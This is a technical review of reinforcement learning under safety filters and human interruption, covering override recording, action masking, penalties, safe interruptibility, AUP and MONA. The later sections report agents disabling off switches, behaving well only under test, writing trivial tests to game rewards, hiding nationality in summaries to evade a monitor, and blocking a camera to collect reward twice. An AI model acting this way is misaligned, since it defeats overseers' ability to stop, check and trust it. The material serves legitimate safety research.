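Discounting makes the threshold of a probability-based critic harder to interpret. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a discounted estimate combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would happen. With γ = 0.99, a certain failure 300 steps away has an estimate of 0.049, which falls just below a 5% threshold. Discounting also makes the chance of reaching a goal safely look too low, but this error errs toward caution. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a correction factor that makes these estimates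 much less conservative.

When outcomes are random, a critic for the safest possible policy has the same problem as the agent that applied its limit again at X. Suppose each step of a task carries a 1% risk of failure, and the robot could stop safely after any step. The critic estimates a 1% risk at each step, so a robot with a 1% limit never stops. Over 100 steps, its chance of failure is 63%. A critic for the corrected policy would also count the risk of later steps, so without discounting, the robot would reject the first step.

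*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) keeps the safest possible policy but adds a changing budget to the state. The agent may take an action only if the lowest expected cost after that action fits within the remaining budget. Some states have no such action, so the method also computes which combinations of state and budget are feasible. If the robot's budget for the whole task were 1% and each step's risk were deducted from it, the robot would have to stop after the first step.

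## When a safety filter changes an action, what should the agent learn from?

A safety critic estimates risk, but some mechanism has to block the risky actions. If a safety filter between the agent and the environment does this, the agent can propose one action and see the results of another. Suppose a cart's motor accepts forces from −10 to 10, but only forces from −3 to 3 are safe in its current state. The agent proposes 8, the filter replaces this with 3, and the cart earns a reward of 1. The learning program has to credit this reward to either 8 or 3.

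### Replacing, projecting and masking unsafe actions

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) groups filters by how they change actions. Replacement executes a safe action that may be unrelated to the proposed one, such as a random safe force or one from a fallback controller. Projection executes the safe action nearest to the proposed one, here 3. Masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions. If there is a short list of actions, masking removes the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, the paper rescales the agent's range to the safe range, so 8 out of 10 becomes 2.4 out of 3.

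| Method | The agent proposes | The cart executes | A matched backup assumes that in the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | any action | the proposal if it is safe, otherwise a substitute | the filter will replace unsafe proposals in the same way |
| Projection | any action | the safe action nearest the proposal | the filter will move unsafe proposals to the nearest safe action |
| Masking | a safe action | the proposal | the agent will choose only among safe actions |

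A hard guarantee requires a model that never classifies an unsafe action as safe, although it may reject some safe ones. Each permitted action must also lead to a state with another permitted action, or the cart could reach a state where every action is unsafe.

### Four ways to record an override

A learning program usually stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways to store a step on which the filter intervened. In all four, the next state and the reward, apart from any penalty, come from the executed action.

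| Record | What the program stores when 8 becomes 3 |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | 8, with a reward of 1 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 8, with a reward of 1 minus a penalty |
| Executed action | 3, with a reward of 1 |
| Both | 8 with the penalty, and 3 without it |

The first and third records are both correct, but they describe different problems. If the program stores the proposal, Q(s, 8) estimates the return from proposing 8 while the filter is running. The filter is then part of the environment, so a max backup can safely include every proposal. If the program stores the executed action, Q(s, 3) estimates the return from applying a force of 3. The program then has no data on what a force of 8 does, so the backup has to exclude it.

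An on-policy method can go wrong when it learns from executed actions, because it assumes its own policy chose the actions in its data. Suppose an agent proposes Rush 80% of the time, Wait 10% and Walk 10%, and the filter replaces Rush with Wait. Wait earns 1 and Walk earns 2, so the average reward is 1.1. A basic policy gradient update raises an action's score if the action did better than average and lowers it if it did worse.

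If the program records proposals, the average update (before multiplying by the step size) is −0.08 for Rush, −0.01 for Wait and +0.09 for Walk. If it records executed actions, the average update is zero for Rush, −0.09 for Wait and +0.09 for Walk. In the second case, the program lowers the score of Wait because of results that came mostly from proposing Rush, and at first the agent proposes Rush as often as before.

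Off-policy methods such as Q-learning don't have this problem. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend storing executed actions only with off-policy methods, and using the penalty where possible.

### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

They tested these options with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each setting. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that moves in a vertical plane. The table shows the quadrotor's average reward after training, with the share of steps on which the filter intervened in brackets. Rewards closer to zero are better. In these runs, the filter replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones.

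| Algorithm | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete actions (on-policy) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| PPO, continuous actions (on-policy) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
| TD3 (off-policy) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| SAC (off-policy) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |

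As the Rush example suggests, PPO agents trained on executed actions kept proposing unsafe actions. The choice of record hardly affected the off-policy methods, including DQN, which scored between −0.05 and −0.07 with all four records.

The pendulum was easier. Most settings had average rewards between −0.06 and −0.15, with almost no interventions after training. The clearest exceptions were again PPO agents trained on executed actions, this time with projection. The continuous version scored −1.14, with interventions on 76% of steps, and the discrete version scored −0.52, with interventions on 28%.

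No filtered agent violated a constraint in either task. On the quadrotor, the unfiltered versions of continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had violation rates of 94% to 96% after training, but unfiltered discrete PPO had no violations and scored −0.11, matching its best filtered version. Replacement did better on average across the five algorithms than projection or masking. Krasowski and colleagues caution that both tasks are simple, and that the penalty could fail elsewhere if it leads the agent to exploit the reward.

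### Masking the maximum in the backup

An agent that removes unsafe actions when it acts also has to remove them from its backup:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, b), where the max covers only actions b that are safe in s′.

If the backup includes unsafe actions that the filter blocks, it can propagate untrained value estimates to earlier states. The agent never takes those actions, so it never corrects the estimates. This is the same extrapolation error that affects agents trained on fixed data.

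Even when value estimates are accurate, the backup still needs the mask. In an example from *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020), an upper path has a return of 3 but passes through an unsafe state, while another path safely returns 2. An ordinary Q-learning agent starts along the upper path. If a safety check then stops it just before the unsafe state, the only option left returns 1. With the mask in the backup, the agent values the upper path at 1 from the start, so it takes the path that returns 2.

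The masked maximum is a non-expansion because the set of safe actions in each state is fixed, so the backup has exactly one fixed point. *RECREG* (2026) proves a similar result for a backup that imitates action replacement and allows some probability of failure. Its fixed point gives the best values obtainable under the filter's restrictions.

Methods that learn a policy directly need a consistent mask too. These methods usually score each action and convert the scores into probabilities. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, study games in which some actions are invalid in some states. The program replaces an invalid action's score with a very large negative number, which makes its probability practically zero. They prove that if the update uses these masked probabilities, it is a valid policy gradient update and does not adjust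 the invalid actions' scores.

Some programs apply the mask only when sampling an action, then update as if there had been no mask. If an agent has four equally likely actions and the mask removes one, it chooses each of the others with probability 1/3, but the update uses 1/4. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which trains agents for a real-time strategy game, reports that this shortcut works as well as masking both steps in simple tasks but does worse in the full game. In a basic policy gradient update with exact advantages, the errors would cancel on average. That may be why the shortcut works in simple tasks, where advantages are easier to estimate.

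Leaving out the mask altogether can suppress useful actions. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that when an agent learns to avoid an action where it is invalid, the network's shared features can also make that action less likely in states the agent hasn't visited. For example, a robot that learns not to use "open door" in corridors may be slow to try it when it first meets a door. A penalty for unsafe proposals might have the same side effect.

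### Is the filter part of the environment or the policy?

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train an agent with projection. The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the critic evaluates the actions the agent proposes, or as the last layer of the policy, so that the critic evaluates the executed actions. With the second approach, the backup must also project the next action. Otherwise, when the next action is unsafe, the backup relies on a value the critic was never trained to estimate.

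Both approaches have the same optimal state values. Whether the designer treats the filter as part of the agent or part of the environment, the agent proposes an action, the filter projects it to the nearest safe action, and the environment responds. Any safe policy is available in both versions, because the filter leaves safe proposals unchanged. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe actions form a convex set, so each proposal has exactly one nearest safe action.

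The two approaches can still learn differently because of action aliasing, where many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action. Suppose the cart's best force is 2, but the agent proposes 5. The filter turns every proposal above 3 into 3, so proposing 4.9 has the same value as proposing 5. An actor that follows the slope of the critic's estimates therefore gets no signal to lower its proposal, and the cart keeps using 3.

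If the filter is part of the environment, the critic has to learn this flat region from data. An imperfect critic may leave some slope there, which can help the agent escape. If the filter is part of the policy, the program calculates exactly how the executed action changes with the proposal. For proposals above 3, the executed action doesn't change, so the actor always gets a slope of zero. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more harm when the filter is part of the policy.

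### What a penalty changes

A common remedy is to subtract w(u − u_safe)² from the reward, where u is the proposed action, u_safe is the executed action and w sets the strength of the penalty. If w = 0.5 and the executed action is 3, proposing 5 lowers the reward by 2 and proposing 4 lowers it by 0.5, so the penalty encourages proposals closer to 3.

In principle, penalizing the agent when the filter intervenes doesn't change which executed policy is best, because the agent can avoid every penalty by proposing the action the filter would have executed. But if the agent's proposals include random noise, it can't stay at the filter's limit without sometimes crossing it, so it may keep further away than the task requires. A penalty also teaches the agent to avoid interventions, which a designer may not want if a human supervisor is the one intervening.

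If the filter is part of the policy, a penalty on the reward doesn't restore the missing slope. Earlier methods add the penalty directly to the actor's training loss. This moves proposals to the edge of the safe set but not inside it, and it doesn't account for later interventions. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second critic to estimate all future penalties for each proposal.

They tested these methods on four tasks with TD3, whose actor outputs a single action instead of a distribution. The results below are average returns, and the columns with a penalty show the best result among the settings tested.

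| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without penalties, putting the filter in the policy did much worse on three of the four tasks, as the theory predicts. With penalties, it did about as well or better. The comparison favors the last column, though, because it reports the best of eight settings (two kinds of penalty with four strengths each), while the second column reports the best of only four. The results also varied widely, with standard deviations of around 20 in some navigation results. Putting the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

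The choice doesn't change the updates of A2C, an on-policy method that draws actions from a distribution and learns only state values, as long as both versions start with the same parameters. The strength of the penalty mattered much more. On the pendulum, A2C's return rose from −177 to −25 with w = 0.5, but only to −156 with w = 2. In the navigation task, where the shortest routes pass close to obstacles, a penalty with w = 2 lowered its return from −19 to −56 and raised interventions from 57 to 100 per episode.

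### When a filter costs no reward

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that, if a filter intervenes only when necessary, an agent that learns perfectly can match the return of the best policy that never fails, even though the filter takes options away.

A state is safe if some policy starting from it is certain to avoid failure forever, and an action is safe if every state it might lead to is safe. A perfect filter φ leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces each unsafe action with a safe one. In the filtered environment, the agent can propose any action, and φ is applied before the action reaches the original environment. By the theorem, if a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible there, then running the policy through the same filter after training gives a return within ε of the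 best safe policy's.

The proof compares two max backups:

max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)],

where E averages over next states, which on the left follow from executing φ(s, a). The two sides are equal because the filter only ever executes safe actions and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Both backups therefore have the same unique fixed point. The filter doesn't actually have to leave safe actions unchanged for this step to work. It is enough that some proposal produces each safe action, as when masking rescales the agent's range to cover exactly the safe forces.

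The hardest requirement to meet is that the filter never block a safe action. Suppose a safe route through a narrow aisle gives a return of 10 and another route gives 6. A filter that overestimates how far the robot might drift keeps it out of the aisle. Even if the agent finds the best policy this filter allows, its return will be 4 lower than that of the best safe policy. A filter that always stops the robot would be perfectly safe, but the robot would never earn any reward. If the filter misses some unsafe actions, the return may be high, but the safety guarantee no longer holds.

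The theorem also requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero. If a drone flies in winds that can be arbitrarily strong, it may have no state from which it is certain to avoid a crash, so the set of safe states would be empty. The designer would have to assume a maximum wind speed or accept some probability of failure. To limit the total probability of failure, the state would then need to include a harm budget.

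The filter must also respond to the same state and proposal in the same way every time. Langlois and Everitt's override, which acts only if the agent submits Continue with probability 1, violates this condition and leaves the agent with no consistent values. A filter that is still learning also changes the agent's problem during training. *RECREG* trains the task policy and the fallback policy together, and the backup becomes correct as the fallback policy approaches the safest possible one.

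Training must also start in safe states, rewards must be bounded, and the learning algorithm must converge in ordinary problems of the same kind, as tabular Q-learning does under the usual conditions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find the optimum or learn quickly.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive quickly around a circle without hitting obstacles or walls. One filter simulated up to 100 steps of a fallback policy after each proposed action, and allowed the action only if the car could stop. It had no violations in five training runs on either task. Another filter used a learned estimate of safety and had some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered agents. The filtered agents' final returns were at least as high as those of the unfiltered agents, and the simulating filter did better than every other method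 on the circle task. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so these results show that an approximate filter can work well, but they don't measure how much return an agent loses when its filter is overcautious.

### Adding a filter only at deployment

A designer might train an agent without a filter, perhaps in a simulator, and add one before using the agent in the real world. The value estimates then assume a policy that the filter blocks. The agent that starts on the upper path and ends up with only 1 has this problem, as does the naive repair robot that travels to a site and then refuses the repair.

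The share of unsafe proposals during training can be a poor guide to how much a filter will reduce performance. Suppose a robot's usual route crosses a wet patch, where it spends 1% of its steps. Once the designer adds a filter, the robot turns back at the edge. Its policy still selects the route across the patch, so it returns to the edge and the filter intervenes again. The filter can then intervene on every second step, and the robot never reaches its destination. By the performance difference formula, the loss depends on the states the filtered policy visits, so the designer has to measure the loss with the filter running.

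Engineers also call this back-and-forth motion chattering, though here the robot oscillates while its policy stays fixed. Oh and colleagues cite several studies in which agents trained without a filter behaved this way.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig studied the problem in simulation and on a real Crazyflie drone in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024). They attribute the unwanted behaviour to the separation between the controller and the filter. They compared how several ways of including the filter in training affected chattering, safety and the amount of data the agent needed, and found that including it improves performance. According to Markgraf and colleagues, these drone experiments also confirmed that penalties proportional to the size of the correction often work better than constant penalties or none.

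Adding a filter late does little harm if the agent has already learned to act safely. The unfiltered discrete PPO agent on the quadrotor had no violations after training, so a filter that rarely blocks safe actions would probably have changed little. Krasowski and colleagues point out that trying unsafe actions can sometimes teach an agent more about its environment. In a simulator, a designer could allow unsafe actions at first and turn on the filter for the last part of training.

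### Removing a filter after training

If an agent trained with a filter later runs without it, proposals that were harmless during training can become dangerous. With the filter in place and no penalty, proposing 4 and proposing 9 have the same value, since both produce a force of 3. An agent may therefore learn to propose 9 and still earn the best possible return. If the designer then removes the filter, the cart applies a force of 9. The theorem of Oh and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it requires the same filter to be used after training.

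Recording executed actions doesn't prevent unsafe behavior once the filter is removed. A Q-learning agent with a masked backup can have accurate values for every safe action, but its estimates for unsafe actions are untrained and may be arbitrary. Without the mask, it takes an unsafe action whenever that action's estimate is the highest. Full masking in a policy gradient method has the same weakness, because updates in a state don't directly lower the scores of actions masked there.

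Intervention counts give some idea of how much trained agents depend on their filters. In Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor task, the TD3 agent trained without a penalty, with the filter as part of the environment, triggered an average of 194 interventions per episode. With a penalty of w = 2, the average fell to 46. In the building energy task, the average fell from 17 to 0, but the return also fell, from −16.1 to −20.9. On the pendulum, even the agent trained without a penalty triggered almost no interventions, so removing the filter would have changed very little on the tested episodes.

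*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) builds the restriction into learning instead of relying on an override. The designer first creates, by hand or from data, a behaviour policy that stays within safe states. It must try a variety of actions but need not perform well. The backup's target then uses this policy, and regularisation keeps the learned policy consistent with it.

A count of zero interventions in testing is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out rare ones. Krasowski and colleagues evaluated their trained agents over 30 episodes. An agent that needs its filter in one episode out of ten still has about a 4% chance of getting through 30 episodes without an intervention. The count also applies only to the tested conditions. Stronger winds or a different starting position could lead the agent to states where it still proposes unsafe actions.

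## When is the mismatch put there on purpose?

A designer usually wants an agent to adapt to a permanent safety filter, but may not want it to adapt to a human operator with a stop button. Being stopped reduces the agent's reward, so if its value estimates include the chance of a stop, it has a reason to prevent one. The designer may therefore prefer estimates that falsely assume nobody will press the button.

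### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If each job counts as one step, going outside is worth 1 without the shutdowns and 0.5 with them. A robot that includes the shutdowns in its estimates therefore stays indoors, even though its designer wanted it to bring boxes in. In another setting, a robot might learn to disable its stop button.

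The first part of their solution changes how an interruption appears in the robot's data. If a person carries the robot inside, the data show a trip that ended indoors without a reward, and even Q-learning will treat this as a fact about the environment. Orseau and Armstrong instead let the button temporarily replace the robot's policy, so that the robot walks inside by itself. In the data, it then looks as if the robot chose to go in. The executed policy is

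μ(a ∣ s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a ∣ s) + [1 − θ I(s)] π(a ∣ s),

where π is the robot's own policy and π_INT is the policy that takes over during an interruption. I(s) sets how likely an interruption is in state s, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that scales this probability down.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop its own policy from becoming optimal for a world without further interruptions. Q-learning meets this definition. Its target uses the highest action value in the next state, whatever the agent does next, so a forced action only teaches it what that action leads to. Ordinary Sarsa does not meet the definition, because its target uses the next action the agent actually takes, which may be a forced one.

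The counterexample has two states and a discount of γ = 0.5. An agent that stays in the first state earns 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. An agent that moves to the second state earns 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but this falls below 1.75 if the operator interrupts it there at least half the time. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where the operator never has to interrupt it. A low number of interruptions can thus be a sign that the agent has learned to avoid them.

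A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in its target from the robot's own policy π, even when the operator forces a different action. Safe Sarsa and Q-learning both have a mismatch by design, since their value estimates assume the robot will follow its own policy, while the policy it executes includes interruptions.

The operator can't interrupt with certainty from the start, because the robot might then never try some of the actions it has to learn about. Orseau and Armstrong let the exploration rate fall as c/√n and θ rise as 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state and c and c′ are constants. The chance of trying any given action is then at least proportional to 1/n, so, as with Singh and colleagues' rule, the robot keeps exploring even though θ approaches 1.

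"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves a weaker version of its safe-interruptibility result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. It leaves open whether every algorithm can be made safely interruptible, including those that search directly for a good policy. Scheduled interruptions may also need a different solution. If the operator stops a robot at 2 a.m. every night, the robot shouldn't resist, but it should finish or secure its work beforehand, which it can't do if it assumes the stop won't happen.

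### Corrective rewards

A designer can also keep the backup and compensate the agent for the interruption. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, add a corrective reward equal to the difference between the value under the old policy and the value under the new one. For Sarsa, this changes the update by

αγ [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)],

where a is the action the agent would have taken in s′, and a′ is the one it takes instead. If a is worth 1 and a′ is worth 0, the correction raises the target by γ, so the agent learns as if it had taken a. For Q-learning the correction is zero, because its target doesn't depend on the policy the agent follows.

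The same method can prepare an agent for a change of goal. Suppose an agent should maximise a reward R now and another reward R′ later. If it knows about the change, it may start preparing for R′ too early. Armstrong and O'Rourke add a single correction just after the change:

C = V*(R) − V(R′).

V*(R) is the most the agent could still have earned under R, and V(R′) is what it will earn under R′. The correction cancels any benefit from preparing for R′, so the best policy before the change is the one that is best for R. After the change, the correction is fixed and the agent maximises R′.

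In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a robot gives wristbands to concert visitors who are old enough to drink, then later sells drinks to anyone with a wristband. A person checks 1% of the visitors and penalises the robot for mistakes. If the robot maximises the combined reward from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband, because this earns 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to visitors who look old enough. With the correction, the robot gives wristbands only to visitors who look old enough, but still serves everyone who has one.

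The method assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that it is unstable, because an agent that deleted the correction would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full V(R′) to make it more stable.

### Which next action does the target use?

Langlois and Everitt study any mechanism that changes an agent's actions, including supervisors, broken motors and exploration noise. The agent submits a policy π, and the mechanism turns it into an executed policy μ. The most direct objective is reward maximisation, which chooses the π that gives the highest

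E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ∣ the agent submits π].

The other three objectives choose the action with the highest Q(s, a), where

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[N(s′)],

and differ only in how they define N, the value of the next state.

| Objective | N(s′) | Learner | How it responds to overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | none | evolution strategies | avoids states with costly overrides and submits policies that don't trigger them |
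| Bellman optimality | max_b Q(s′, b) | Q-learning | ignores them |
| Value of the intended policy | Σ_b π(b ∣ s′) Q(s′, b) | Virtual Sarsa | ignores them |
| Value of the executed policy | Σ_b μ(b ∣ s′) Q(s′, b) | Empirical Sarsa | avoids states with costly overrides |

Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and move towards those that get the most reward. Virtual Sarsa uses the same target as Safe Sarsa, while Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa.

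The mechanism doesn't appear in the equations for Bellman optimality or the intended policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that the solutions to these equations are the optimal values and policies of the same environment without overrides. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides only in later steps. Its Q(s, a) is the value of actually executing a now, regardless of whether the mechanism will allow it. The empirical Sarsa objective may have no solution, as the earlier example with Stop, Fall and Continue showed.

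Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ignores overrides, which makes it a counterexample to the earlier suggestion in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) that on-policy learners, unlike off-policy ones, adapt to such changes. The distinction also doesn't cover REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, which Langlois and Everitt found behaves differently from all four learners. They left a precise description of its behavior to future work.

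### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four learners on two tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In Off-Switch, the agent has to reach a goal, but a supervisor may stop it permanently on the way. The agent can prevent this by first going to a button that disables the off switch. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky on the path gives a small reward, but after drinking it the agent mostly makes random moves. Their versions differed slightly from the originals. For example, the Whisky-Gold grid was smaller, and the random moves tended to lead away from the goal.

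| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

A designer would want "no" in both columns, but no learner achieved this. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa in Off-Switch were also unstable, switching between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed step size.

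To see why the answers come in opposite pairs, suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 in both tasks and there is no discounting. The supervisor stops the agent half the time, and disabling the switch gives a reward of −2. Drinking the whisky gives a reward of 1, but an agent that drinks it reaches the goal only half the time.

| Choice | Value if overrides are ignored | Average return |
|---|---|---|
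| Leave the off switch alone | 10 | 5 |
| Disable the off switch | 8 | 8 |
| Drink the whisky | 11 | 6 |
| Avoid the whisky | 10 | 10 |

A learner that ignores overrides overestimates its first option by 5 in each task, so it leaves the switch alone and drinks the whisky. A learner that allows for overrides does the opposite. Both tasks have the same structure, and the rewards don't show that the designer wants the agent to accept the loss of 5 in the switch task but avoid it in the whisky task.

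Langlois and Everitt's remedy is to have the designer decide which changes count as part of the environment. As with a safety filter, this depends on which action the program stores. In Whisky-Gold, the program can store the submitted action, so Q-learning learns that drinking makes the goal harder to reach. In Off-Switch, it keeps storing the executed action, and Q-learning continues to ignore the supervisor.

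The remedy works only if the change depends solely on the current state and the action the agent submits there. A supervisor who inspects the agent's whole policy doesn't meet this condition, because the same submitted action could have different results depending on what the agent would do in other states.

A third experiment used a supervisor of this kind, who tested the agent in a simulation before letting it act. The reward had an exploitable flaw. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to exploit it openly, and the supervisor stopped them. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervised task. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by learning to behave well in the test and exploit the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low returns, because the supervisor can tell from their failures that the reward is flawed.

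### Wrong values for a sensible problem

The Q-learning agent that leaves the off switch alone has inaccurate values, since it expects 10 but averages 5. It isn't plan-consistent either, because it doesn't reach the goal as planned on half its trips. But its behaviour is rationalisable, because the policy it submits is optimal for the problem of reaching the goal when nobody intervenes.

The delivery robot on the ledge also solved a well-defined problem, but nobody wanted it to ignore its own tendency to fall. Here the designer does want the agent to act as if it won't be stopped, even though it then earns 5 on average instead of the 8 it could earn by disabling the switch.

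Ignoring interruptions doesn't give the agent a reason to protect the operator's ability to interrupt. If the shortest route to the goal crossed the button that disables the switch, a Q-learning agent would take that route. Langlois and Everitt also note that such agents don't detect or avoid damage to themselves if the damage only changes which actions they execute. The designer also can't use the agent's values as forecasts, because a factory that planned its deliveries on an expected 10 would receive only half that amount.

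### Values for goals the agent never pursues

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses a different deliberate mismatch to discourage side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Besides its main reward R, the agent has several auxiliary rewards, and for each one it learns how much it could earn if it pursued nothing else. It then pays a penalty for any action that changes these values compared with doing nothing:

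R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

Q_i is the optimal action value for auxiliary reward i, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each Q_i comes from a max backup that assumes the agent will devote itself to reward i from the next step on, which it never does. The values are meant to measure what the agent would be able to do, rather than predict what it will earn, so a large change suggests that an action has destroyed options or given the agent more power.

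Suppose an operator is about to switch a robot off with probability ½. If it stays on, it can earn 10 from its task or from either of two auxiliary rewards. Disabling the switch reduces its task reward by 2 but raises its expected return from 5 to 8. It also raises each auxiliary value from 5 to 10, a total change of 10. The penalty is λ times this change divided by the starting total of 10, which equals λ. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone if λ is greater than 3, its gain in expected return.

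This calculation requires auxiliary values that include the chance of a shutdown. If the robot learned them with a backup that ignores interruptions, they would be 10 whether or not it disabled the switch, so the penalty would be zero. The two deliberate mismatches can therefore work against each other.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in small gridworlds where the reward didn't mention the side effects. In one, the agent had to move a crate out of its way without pushing it into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it. In another, it could disable an off switch. AUP avoided the side effects even though the auxiliary rewards were random and unrelated to what the designer wanted. Penalising gains as well as losses matters for the off switch because disabling it gives the agent more options. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020),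 used a single random auxiliary reward in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent still completed its tasks, with fewer side effects.

One objection is that λ is hard to set, because the agent accepts the penalty if λ is too low and does nothing if it is too high. The comparison with doing nothing also restarts at each step, so any change the agent has made becomes part of the new baseline. And random rewards may miss harms that matter to people but hardly affect what the agent can do.

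Stuart Armstrong has raised another objection that follows directly from the mismatch. The auxiliary values measure what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent might build a second agent to pursue the main reward while keeping its own abilities almost unchanged. The second agent could have a large effect on the world without the first receiving a large penalty.

### Removing later reward from the backup

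Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the agent's own later rewards from the backup. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a plan that the designer wouldn't want and that needs at least two steps to work.

An ordinary target is r + γV(s′). MONA replaces it with

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. If the agent learns by policy gradient, the program splits each recorded episode into single steps and trains on each step separately. A step that sets up a later exploit gets no credit for the exploit's reward, so training reinforces it only if it also looks good to the overseer.

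The agent can still make long-term plans, but training rewards only the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r_A equals the expected value of the next state under an optimal policy, the agent becomes optimal too. (With discounting, this value has to include the factor γ.) If r_A gives the value under an expert's policy instead, the agent does at least as well as the expert. One-step offline methods make the same single improvement to the policy that collected their data.

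The MONA paper also shows that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent could therefore still try to mislead the overseer about its current action.

### What MONA prevented

Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards, so the methods differed only in how they treated later reward. In the first task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times, followed by code that returned a constant. It got a high reward but did badly on separate tests. The MONA model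 got a lower training reward but wrote much better code. This held across ten training runs of each method.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then used only its summary to accept or reject the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The task was designed so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while their finances predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model could average at most 0.4 without using nationality.

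The ordinary model scored higher than this while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe applicants of some nationalities in a more negative tone, and its later decision relied on that tone. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the same change barely affected its score.

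The monitor had little influence. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary model still hid it. They suspect that the model tended to avoid the subject even before training.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small gridworld where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps of later reward the backup included. With one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, but it became more likely to block the camera as more steps were included. Noise in the approval made the agent worse at the task, and the backup had to include more steps for it to perform well. In another experiment,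 they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA made it stop.

### Why better forecasts can bring the exploit back

The overseer could estimate later reward more accurately by letting a model finish the task and observing the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. A separate model with fixed weights made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because this led the fixed model to decisions that earned more reward.

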